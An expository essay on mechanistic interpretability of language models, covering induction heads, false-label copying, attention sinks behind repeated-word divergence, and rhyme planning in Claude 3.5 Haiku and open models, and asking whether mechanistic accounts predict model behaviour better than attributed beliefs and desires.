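Early in training, the difference was below 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, it jumped to about 0.4, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. It then stayed near that level for the rest of training, in both small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window in every model with more than one layer. One-layer models never formed them and never acquired much in-context learning.

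Two changes can happen together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The mixed key contains information about the preceding token, so the circuit no longer needs a separate previous-token head. If induction heads cause the jump, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show it, and deeper models might show it earlier than usual. Both predictions held. Olsson and colleagues published the predictions and results together, so readers can't check which came first, but the predictions could easily have failed. No assumption about what a network believes or wants would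 lead anyone to expect that mixing neighboring keys gives it a new ability.

The rule also implies that some predictions should get worse during the jump. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" first appears. After the jump, the model predicted "Potter" less well. Someone who assumes that training makes a network steadily better at its aim would not have predicted that it would get worse at this token. Olsson and colleagues call the passage an anecdote, although they report the same pattern for other tokens in it.

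They also removed heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the measured in-context learning, apparently because the damaged model predicted some tokens poorly until it had enough context to copy them. In small models that also had multi-layer perceptrons, they considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so their claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rested on correlation and analogy.

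### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Translation is a kind of copying that puts the same meaning into different words. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their largest model that copied random tokens and also attended to the matching word when a text repeated a sentence in another language. But a rule that copies one token at a time doesn't explain how a model handles words that have different numbers of tokens in the two languages.

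Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models have two sets of heads for copying from the context. Token induction heads copy the next token, as in the original circuit, while concept induction heads copy a whole word or name. Suppose "windowpane" consists of the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". A token head about to copy the word attends to "window", while a concept head attends to "ane", where the hidden state has collected the meaning of the whole word.

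Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words by building prompts in which a word of several tokens followed a random string, and the string then appeared again. They recorded each head's output just before the word was due to reappear and inserted it into a second run, where the first half of the prompt contained unrelated tokens. They then checked whether the model became more likely to write the word's second token. A head that raises the probability of a token two steps ahead is probably carrying the whole word. They scored token heads by their effect on the next token of a random string. They drew the random tokens from shuffled documents to avoid the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo had described.

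The highest-scoring heads on the two measures hardly overlapped. Feucht and colleagues then gave models a list of ten words followed by a parallel list to complete, with 1,024 prompts for each task. When they ablated the concept heads of Llama 2 7B, the model got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. When they ablated the token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy English words either way. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia 6.9B.

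With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 7B began to paraphrase whole sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. In one sentence it dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and rearranged the rest. Llama 3 8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote a one-line version of the same program.

Someone predicting from beliefs and desires would have correctly expected the intact model to copy exactly. To predict what the ablated model does, they would have to know which ability the ablation removed. Once they know, mental-state terms become useful again. If the model "remembers the meaning but has lost the wording", we should expect it to paraphrase and to fail to copy nonsense. Feucht and colleagues draw a similar comparison with patients who, after a brain injury, read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

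### One repeated word in a list of five hundred

The experiments with repeated sequences give a model many chances to detect the repetition, whereas Bajaj and colleagues gave it only one. They listed 500 common words in random order, added a second copy of a word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each listed word coming next. They averaged over 5,000 random orders to cancel out links in meaning, such as "blue" making "sky" more likely.

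A model that follows the induction rule should give the word after the first copy a much higher probability than the other words. People doing a similar memory task, by contrast, tend to recall one word from a list and then words that were near it in either direction, with some preference for going forward. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma fit the rule, with probability peaking sharply at the following word. The base version of Mistral gave the highest probability to repeating the same word, and both versions of Llama gave the words nearly equal probabilities.

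Bajaj and colleagues then removed heads in order of their induction scores. The table gives the probability that the instruction-tuned models assigned to the following word. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 500 words would give each one 0.2%.

| Model | Mean induction score | Probability with 1 head removed | Probability with 100 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.065% | 0.060% |
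| Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.42% | 0.018% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.35% | 0.16% |

Removing induction heads greatly lowered the probability of the following word in three of the four models. General damage from removing heads doesn't explain the drop, because removing random heads raised this probability in every model except the base version of Gemma. Attributed beliefs and desires give no grounds for predicting that removing one set of heads would lower the probability and removing another would raise it.

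The table also shows that the rule "after A again, write B" is a poor forecast of the next word. Even Mistral gave B a probability of only about 4%, so the forecast would nearly always have been wrong. An ideal predictor would not give B a high probability here either, since one repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list is about to repeat. A head's attention pattern does not determine how much its output affects the final probabilities. Llama's average induction score was higher than Qwen's, but Llama hardly favored B at all.

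Bajaj and colleagues also tested copying that the prompt clearly called for. They showed models lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and left the last list for the models to copy. Llama and Qwen could do this, and removing induction heads hurt their performance more than removing random heads. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task.

### Wrong answers in the prompt

Users often give a model a few worked examples before a question, which researchers call few-shot prompting. If the examples contain wrong answers, the model may copy the errors even on questions it would otherwise get right. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied this with 14 text classification datasets. They swapped the labels consistently within each prompt so that, for example, every positive review was labeled "negative".

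GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5% with correct examples and 37.4% with swapped ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the same wrong label as the examples, which suggests it was copying the error rather than merely being confused.

Whether GPT-J's copying of wrong labels counts against belief-desire attribution depends on which desires we attribute. Someone who reasons that the model knows the answer and wants to tell the truth will wrongly expect a correct label. But a helpful assistant might assume the user means something by the labels and adopt them. GPT-J isn't a chat model, so the fairest aim to attribute to it is producing plausible text, and a network with that aim should continue the pattern. The copying wasn't predicted from the mechanism either, since Min and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that wrong labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy.

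Examining the model's internals did allow new predictions about the effects of altering it. Halawi and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. Correct and swapped examples led to similar accuracy until around layer 13, after which swapped examples made the model less accurate. When they switched off everything after layer 16, accuracy with swapped examples rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.5 points. Switching off just the late attention heads had almost the same effect, but switching off just the late multi-layer perceptrons did very little.

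They suspected that a few heads in the late layers were copying the false labels, and called these "false induction heads". Such a head attends to the labels of earlier examples from the same category as the question and makes the model more likely to output those labels. To find these heads, they used a toy dataset of objects with swapped labels, such as "sport" for a vegetable, and chose the five heads in GPT-J that attended most selectively to the labels of matching examples.

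Removing these five heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average across the 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads on the toy task, so the other datasets were a fair test of whether the finding generalized. The heads accounted for less of the gap when only half of the labels were wrong.

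Attributing knowledge to the model also helped in this research. Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model knows the right answer but says the wrong one, so they looked for the right answer in the earlier layers. They also considered a rival explanation, that the model learns new meanings for the labels. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the earlier layers no longer did better than chance when given misleading examples, which suggests that the real meanings of the labels had made a difference.

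Later researchers found that copying is only part of the process. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies two further groups of heads that help a model follow false examples. It also argues that the heads can find the earlier answer and apply a function to it, such as adding one, instead of copying it unchanged.

False statements in a prompt can also compete with facts the model learned in training. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that in 62.3% of the sentences in a dataset used to study this competition, the subject already contains the correct answer, much as "Toyota Corolla" contains the name of the car's maker. A head that seems to suppress a false statement may therefore just be copying the true answer from the subject.

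### Other components that affect copying

Removing a head can show that it contributes to copying, but other components may contribute as much. Saldaña Ulloa removed the highest-scoring induction head from each of eight small models and compared the damage on a copying task with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. Removing the induction head did significantly more damage in three models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the multi-layer perceptron from the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia 70M, it lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. A perceptron is much larger than a single head, so this doesn't show that the perceptron is specialized for copying.

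Across the eight models, those with higher induction scores tended to show more in-context learning, but the correlation of 0.57 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.139$). With so few models, all with similar induction scores, only a very strong relationship would have shown up clearly. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the induction score can predict which of two models will learn more from its prompt.

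Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, identified some of the relevant parts of the perceptrons. They collected 1,000 texts in which a model had started repeating itself and looked for the units whose activity rose most when the repetition began, which they call repetition neurons. They then had Llama 3.1 8B learn from ten examples to label strings such as "XHXH" as "Foo" and patternless strings as "Bar", and also gave it four similar tasks.

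Ablating the top 3% of induction heads lowered the share of patterned examples that the model labeled correctly by 53 to 77 percentage points. Ablating 250 repetition neurons in the last layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Ablating both lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. The model usually also became more accurate on patternless examples, so part of the drop was a shift toward answering "Bar".

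Removing induction heads reduces unwanted repetition but ruins the model's ability to learn from examples. Doan and colleagues found that removing repetition neurons from the middle layers also reduced repetition, but had little effect on learning from examples or on translation quality. Describing the model as wanting to repeat itself wouldn't help anyone find this intervention.

Copying also can't explain every kind of in-context learning. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that a model that could only copy would fail whenever the correct label was missing from the examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a second proposed mechanism, function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. The evidence from Olsson and colleagues concerned general improvement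 over a long text, and a model could improve this way without being good at a particular few-shot task. Someone who knows only about the induction heads may therefore predict literal copying well but few-shot accuracy badly.

Godey and Artzi found that the number of induction heads in a model does not indicate how well it copies, even when the copying is literal. Their copy-paste models have an extra output component that can copy a token directly from an earlier position in the text. On a short random sequence repeated once, these models copied better than ordinary models of the same size, though they had only 4 induction heads compared with 13 to 15. The extra component probably does some of the copying that induction heads would otherwise do, so the result is consistent with the original account of the circuit.

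The ordinary models also copied less reliably as the random sequence grew longer. When 1,024 random tokens appeared twice, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters had an average loss of 13.8 on the second half, which is worse than the 10.8 from a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The model had induction heads and had been trained on longer texts than this, so someone applying the copying rule would have confidently predicted that it would copy the sequence, and would have been wrong. Someone who assumed that the network wants to predict the next token and can see the first copy would have made the same mistake.

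## Attention sinks and the failure to repeat one word

When asked to write a word such as "poem" over and over, several language models eventually drift into unrelated text. Both methods seem to predict that the model will keep going for as long as the user likes. The Assistant understands the request and has no reason to object, and induction heads should keep copying "poem" because it has followed every earlier "poem". *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pythia 12B, given only the word "as" repeated, began to explain how 3D printing works. The paper traces this failure, repeated-word divergence, to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of a head's attention regardless of their meaning.

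### Heads with nothing to find

Because its weights must sum to one, an attention head can't ignore every token. Suppose 1,000 tokens all score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.1%, and the head adds the average of a thousand irrelevant values to the hidden state. Now suppose that the first token always scores 10. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 1000\,e^{0}} = \frac{22{,}026}{23{,}026} \approx 0.96$$

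and the other thousand tokens share the remaining 4%. If the value at the first token is close to zero, the head now adds almost nothing. It can still respond to a real match, because a token that scored 15 would take more than 99% of the weight.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that developers put at the start of each text. The marker has the smallest value and the apostrophe the largest. Sinks like this are very common. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start marker.

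### Discarding the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues came across attention sinks while trying to let models handle text of unlimited length (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). A program that runs a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with the text, so an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the entries for the most recent tokens.

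In one experiment, Llama 2 13B processed a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only the latest 1,024. Its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, rose to 5,158, so it predicted about as badly as if it were choosing evenly among 5,158 tokens. When it kept the first four tokens of the book along with the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40.

A person who had just read the last thousand words of a novel would hardly miss its first four. Someone who attributes the aim of predicting text to the network would therefore expect little harm from discarding the first four tokens. Those tokens need not contain anything important, since the perplexity was still only 5.60 when Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks. The model also stays fluent if the program discards all the stored entries and reprocesses the recent text for each new token, though this is much slower. The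 failing method has, if anything, more information, because its stored entries can carry traces of earlier text.

In the worked example, removing the first token raises the weight on each of the other thousand tokens from about 0.004% to 0.1%. A head that had added almost nothing now adds a mix of irrelevant values, and the same happens in many heads at once.

The damage varied between models. The table gives the perplexity when Xiao and colleagues kept different numbers of first tokens and filled the rest of the store with recent tokens.

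| Model | None kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Someone who knew only that models have attention sinks could have predicted that discarding the first tokens would hurt all four models, but not that it would ruin Llama 2 and only weaken Falcon.

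Xiao and colleagues suspected that some models need several first tokens because their training texts did not all begin with the same one. If so, a model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text should need only that token. They trained small models to test this, and the one with the dedicated token reached a perplexity of 18.01 when they kept only that token. An ordinary model reached 18.49 with one first token and 18.05 with two, so the prediction held, though the difference was small.

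### Why sinks form

Because a head's attention weights must sum to one, its unused weight has to go somewhere, but this doesn't explain how so many heads come to put that weight on the same token.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries in the hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one hidden state of Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four of some 40,000 entries were this large. The large entries belonged to the first token and the first period or line break, and these tokens received most of the attention in later layers.

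Sun and colleagues then set the four massive activations to zero. Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did not lower accuracy. When they set the massive activations to their average values, accuracy was 68.94%, so the model depends on these activations being large, but they don't carry information about the particular text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma 3 can exceed the range of a common 16-bit number format, which makes the computation produce infinities.

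Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's key closely matches the direction of other tokens' queries, which gives it a high score, while its value is small. They concluded that the first token mainly absorbs spare attention. To test this, they gave each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to the extra key, and the model predicted text as well as before.

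Gu and colleagues also trained models without the sum-to-one rule, passing each score separately through a sigmoid, a function that returns a number between 0 and 1. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In models with about a billion parameters, 45.11% of heads had a sink under softmax and 2.46% under the sigmoid, and the sigmoid model's loss was only slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07). In smaller models, sinks returned when the sigmoid scores were divided by their total so that the weights again summed to one. This is good evidence that the rule itself causes sinks.

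Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks, which leave many heads nearly idle, help a model by limiting how much information mixes between tokens. Too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' hidden states hard to tell apart. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's hidden states if they had removed the start marker.

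This account implies that sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks when the texts were only 128 tokens long. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the start marker at least 80% of their attention was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues had found stronger sinks in larger models only in the Pythia family. But they used a threshold of 30%, which nearly all heads in Llama 3 8B already passed, so their measure could hardly increase in larger Llama models.

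*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax models need sinks for tasks that depend on a trigger. The task performed by Gemma's apostrophe head fits this description.

### How a repeated word activates the sink circuit

Yona and colleagues worked out how Llama 2 7B creates its sink. Many heads in the first layer give a token's own key a low score, so a token normally attends to others. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is one, which leaves a recognizable mark on its hidden state. In the next layer, a couple of neurons in the multi-layer perceptron respond to this mark by adding very large values to the hidden state. These values are the massive activations, and they cause heads in later layers to attend to the first token.

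The first layer therefore marks any token that has only itself to attend to. In ordinary text, that is just the first token. But near the end of a long run of the word "poem", nearly everything a token can attend to is another copy of itself.

A short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the text consists of $k$ tokens of instructions followed by $n$ copies of one word. Most recent models encode position only in the queries and keys, so in the first layer every copy has the same value, $v$. At the last copy, a head's result is

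$$p\,\bar{v} + (1 - p)\,v, \qquad p \le \frac{k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $p$ is the total weight on the instructions, $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of their values, and $\delta$ is the largest gap between any two scores. As $n$ grows, $p$ shrinks toward zero and the head's result approaches $v$. A head would produce exactly $v$ if the word stood alone, because a lone token gives itself all the weight.

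If the instructions are 10 tokens long and each token scores 4 points higher than each copy of the word, the instructions receive about 98% of the attention weight after 10 copies, 35% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000.

Yona and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with any number of layers. Informally, as the number of repetitions grows, the hidden state at the last copy converges to the hidden state the word would have if it were the entire text. In the limit, the model will therefore continue as though the text were the single word "poem" with no instructions before it.

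The theorem concerns endless repetition, but real prompts are finite, so Yona and colleagues tested whether it matters in practice by repeating words such as "cat" up to 500 times after a short prefix. As the repetitions increased, the output of Llama 2's first attention layer moved steadily closer to its output for the word alone.

### The ablation and the patch

If the same neurons enlarge the hidden states of the first token and the repeated words, switching them off should shrink both. Yona and colleagues gave Llama 2 several words, each repeated many times, and set a sink neuron's output to zero. The hidden states shrank at both the repeated words and the first token. They saw the same pattern in Llama 1, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

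Creating sinks took 450 repetitions in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3. Someone who tested Llama 3 with a thousand repetitions might have concluded that the explanation was wrong. Some words, including "dust", created no sinks in Llama 2, and the account doesn't explain why. All four models had sink neurons, but the way the first layer marks the first token was specific to Llama 2.

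*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even simpler trigger for massive activations. A single entry in the input to one perceptron controls whether a token develops them, and that entry's position is fixed for any given model. Reading the entry should be enough to predict which tokens will become sinks.

The model needs the sink at the first token, and switching off the sink neurons would remove it. Yona and colleagues therefore designed a patch that leaves the first token unchanged. It takes the neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and writes that value at every later position. They report from a few examples that this prevents the divergence, but they don't say how often it works.

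Yona and colleagues also ran five standard benchmarks to check for side effects. Llama 2's scores changed by between -0.18 and +0.97 points. The largest drop was 1.83 points, for Llama 1 on a truthfulness test. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on all five tests, which the researchers consider negligible.

The patch acts after the first attention layer, so it can't restore any information about the instructions that this layer has lost. If the model resumes repeating the word anyway, then at these lengths the false sinks cause the failure, and the instructions still have enough influence for the model to follow them. If the patch had removed the false sinks without fixing the behavior, that would have suggested that the model fails because the instructions have lost too much influence.

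### When each part was known

Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks in September 2023. That November, Nasr and colleagues reported repeated-word divergence in ChatGPT and other models. They also noticed that the hidden states of repeated tokens came to resemble that of the start marker, but they offered only an intuitive explanation, and a fuller one came much later.

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues filled whole prompts with copies of one token. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell to zero in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but was still 62% in GPT-2 XL. They derived this difference from the architecture. In the Mistral and Llama models, identical tokens have identical hidden states, so they all develop massive activations and the attention spreads across them. GPT-2 adds information about position to each embedding, which makes the copies differ. In March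 2025, Yona and colleagues connected these facts to the models' failure to repeat a word.

Much of the argument depends only on the architecture, so someone could have derived and tested that part years earlier. Since nobody is known to have done so, the account, however good, explains the original failure after the fact.

The explanation led to a new prediction. If the failure starts with how the first layer marks tokens, other sequences that receive the same mark should also produce false sinks, even without exact repetition. Yona and colleagues found sequences of differing tokens that activated the same neurons and produced similarly large hidden states, and they report that these sequences also make the model diverge. They published the prediction and result together and did not measure how often the model diverged, so the evidence is stronger for the hidden states than for the behavior.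 Still, the prediction could have failed, and an explanation fitted only to repeated words would not have suggested it.

### Boredom, forgetting and the next "poem"

Repeating a word is easy, and a model may do it correctly hundreds of times before it diverges. Someone predicting from the beliefs and desires they attribute to the model would therefore confidently expect it to continue. This prediction is usually right for the twenty or thirty repetitions a user might realistically want, and the mechanism gives no reason to expect otherwise.

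Attributing boredom to the Assistant doesn't correct the forecast for longer runs. We would expect a bored person to stop, complain or ask what the exercise was for, but not to start explaining 3D printing in the middle of a task.

Forgetting is a better explanation, but it accounts for only some of the evidence. The idea that the Assistant wants to comply but loses track of the request fits the shrinking influence of the instructions and correctly implies that longer runs are riskier. But a person who had forgotten the request and was looking at a page filled with "poem" would still guess that the next word was "poem". Forgetting also gives us no reason to expect that resetting one neuron at every word after the first would fix the problem, or that GPT-2's way of encoding position would matter.

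Assuming that the model aims to predict the next word does not forecast its behavior any better. Each additional "poem" is further evidence that the next word will be "poem", so a model with this aim should give "poem" a higher probability as the run grows. The theorem implies that the model increasingly behaves as though there were only one "poem", so the two forecasts diverge as the run gets longer.

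### Gated attention and learned sinks

Newer designs let a head produce no output without using a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, of Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, multiply each head's result $Y$ by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Here $X$ is the hidden state at the current position, $W$ is a set of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The operator $\odot$ multiplies each entry of $Y$ by its own gate value between 0 and 1. When the gate values are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

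In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In the layer with the strongest sink, the share fell from 83% to 4%. The gated models also did slightly better on most benchmarks. Massive activations shrank too, with the average largest activation falling from about 1,053 to 94 in the same comparison, according to figures cited in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). The paper adds that a gate shared by all heads shrank the activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token, so attention sinks can remain in a model without massive activations.

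Gated models will probably repeat a word for longer than ungated models, but not forever. Qiu and colleagues did not test this. The sink circuit suggests that the problem should largely disappear, because without neurons that enlarge the first token, a long run has nothing to activate by mistake. But the theorem suggests that a long enough run should still cause trouble. The gate depends only on the hidden state at the current position, so if the last "poem" has nearly the same hidden state as a lone "poem", the gate will treat them nearly alike. Yona and colleagues similarly say that their own patch doesn't fully remove the weakness of this kind of transformer.

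With a learned sink, such as the extra key that Gu and colleagues added, a lone word no longer has to receive all the attention weight, because the extra key is always available. If the key scores 10 points higher than the word, a lone word receives about 0.005% of the weight, while 1,000 copies together receive about 4%. The first layer could therefore tell a long run from a first token. This should reduce false marking, but it should not protect the instructions, because the copies still outweigh them as the run grows.

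Some large models now combine gating with other changes. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 replace softmax attention with a mechanism that updates a fixed-size memory, and the other 24 use gated attention. The theorem assumes softmax attention in every layer, so it gives no firm prediction for this model. Rizwan and colleagues also trained four models of about a million parameters each, in which gating did not reproduce the effect Qiu and colleagues had found. Results from models that small are weak evidence about Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but they are a reason to measure sinks in each new model instead of assuming from its design that it has none.

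Llama 3 8B was the newest model in which Yona and colleagues examined the circuit, and Rizwan and colleagues measured attention and recall without asking their models to repeat a word. So it is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still diverge when asked to do this. Testing a public chatbot would not settle the question, because the developer may have added a filter that stops long repetitions or trained the Assistant to cut them short. The chatbot could then behave as belief-desire attribution predicts even if the underlying network still had the fault.

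Newer models that fail with repeated words may do so for a different reason. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) studied models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families that miscounted how often a word appeared in a list. Probes could read the correct count from the hidden states almost perfectly, and attention over the repeated words had not collapsed, whereas the attention account might suggest that the copies had become indistinguishable. The error came from a perceptron block late in the network, which replaced the correct count with a fixed wrong answer. Someone who had extended the sink explanation to counting would have predicted the failure correctly but tried to repair the wrong part of the model.

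## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

To finish a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the first line and makes sense. Someone who treats the model as a poet might expect it to pick that word early and build the line toward it, because a writer who leaves the rhyme until last often gets stuck. Someone who knows only that the model outputs one token at a time might expect it to write a plausible line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Both would predict a rhyme, so we can't tell from the finished poem which of them is right about the process.

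Either expectation could be wrong. Some poets improvise, and a model that outputs one token at a time can still prepare a later token, because attention heads at later positions can use what the model computed at earlier ones.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When Haiku picks the most likely token at each step, it continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

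"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the origin of "rabbit" using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This is a second network trained to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptrons with features that are easier for people to interpret. The researchers used it to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features raised or lowered which others on this one prompt, and followed the graph backward from "rabbit".

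Much of the influence on the rhyme word traced back to the line break, which is a token of its own. The first line's ending activated features for its rhyme sound, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Those features later helped raise the score of "rabbit" at the end of that line.

The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by altering Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". They then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token of the prompt in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

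The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable, as in "like a starving rabbit". With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku used wording that suited "habit" instead. In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, for example, injecting "rabbit" produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". They may have counted somewhat leniently, since one of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

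The "green" result is hard to explain by attributing to Haiku a desire to rhyme. A poet who wanted a rhyme for "grab it" and happened to think of "green" would reject it, but Haiku wrote a sensible line that didn't rhyme. The researchers may have changed what Haiku intended, and not just made it think of a word, but telling which requires knowing what the feature does in the circuit.

These experiments are strong evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but weak evidence of how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Haiku may not have planned the rhyme. They say that their graphs give satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are the successes.

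### The guess that Haiku would improvise

Lindsey and colleagues write that they first hypothesized that the model improvised its rhymes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, says more strongly that the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". The researchers expected to find two parallel paths meeting at the end of the line, one to make sure the last word made sense and the other to make sure it rhymed.

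Both accounts came out on the same day as the result, so there is no earlier record of the guess. The surprise may also be exaggerated, since it makes a better story. Still, the guess was probably real, because the two accounts agree and describe the expected circuit in detail.

The wrong guess doesn't count against mechanistic forecasts in general, because the researchers hadn't derived it from Haiku's weights or from any circuit they had found. They had reasoned from the way language models produce text. The expectation that Haiku would work like a planning poet was more accurate, but it was too vague to suggest looking at the line break or expecting two candidate words there. The researchers needed the circuit to know where to intervene to change the ending.

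### Steering the rhyme in open models

Outsiders can't examine Haiku's internals, so *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It split planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later word at an earlier position. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words in between.

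They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ing". To steer a model from rhyme $A$ to rhyme $B$, they computed

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_B - \bar{h}_A)$$

where $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ are the average hidden states, at one position and layer, over 85 lines ending in each rhyme. They added $s$ to the hidden state at that one position in new prompts and let the model write the second line.

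Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. All but the weakest at rhyming produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

It did not work in Llama 3.1 8B. Maar and colleagues found a feature in both of the smaller models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, that responds to words rhyming with "night". In Gemma, the feature is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second line, when no rhyme is left to plan. Llama's feature isn't active at line breaks, which may explain why it did not work there.

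Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models with about a billion parameters or more. Their last-word steering doesn't support a claim that broad, because a model that improvised would respond to it in the same way. Such a model would use the altered sound from the first line when it came to the rhyme. Similarly, a person who misread the first line's last word as "light" would rhyme with "light" whether or not they planned ahead.

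A test that hides the first line gives better evidence. The researchers deleted the last word of each second line a model had written, then asked the model to supply one without seeing the first line. If the model had written the line to lead up to its rhyme, the new word should often have the same rhyme. It did so more often than chance in every model, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme almost as often. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" suggest "light" even to someone who hasn't seen the first line.

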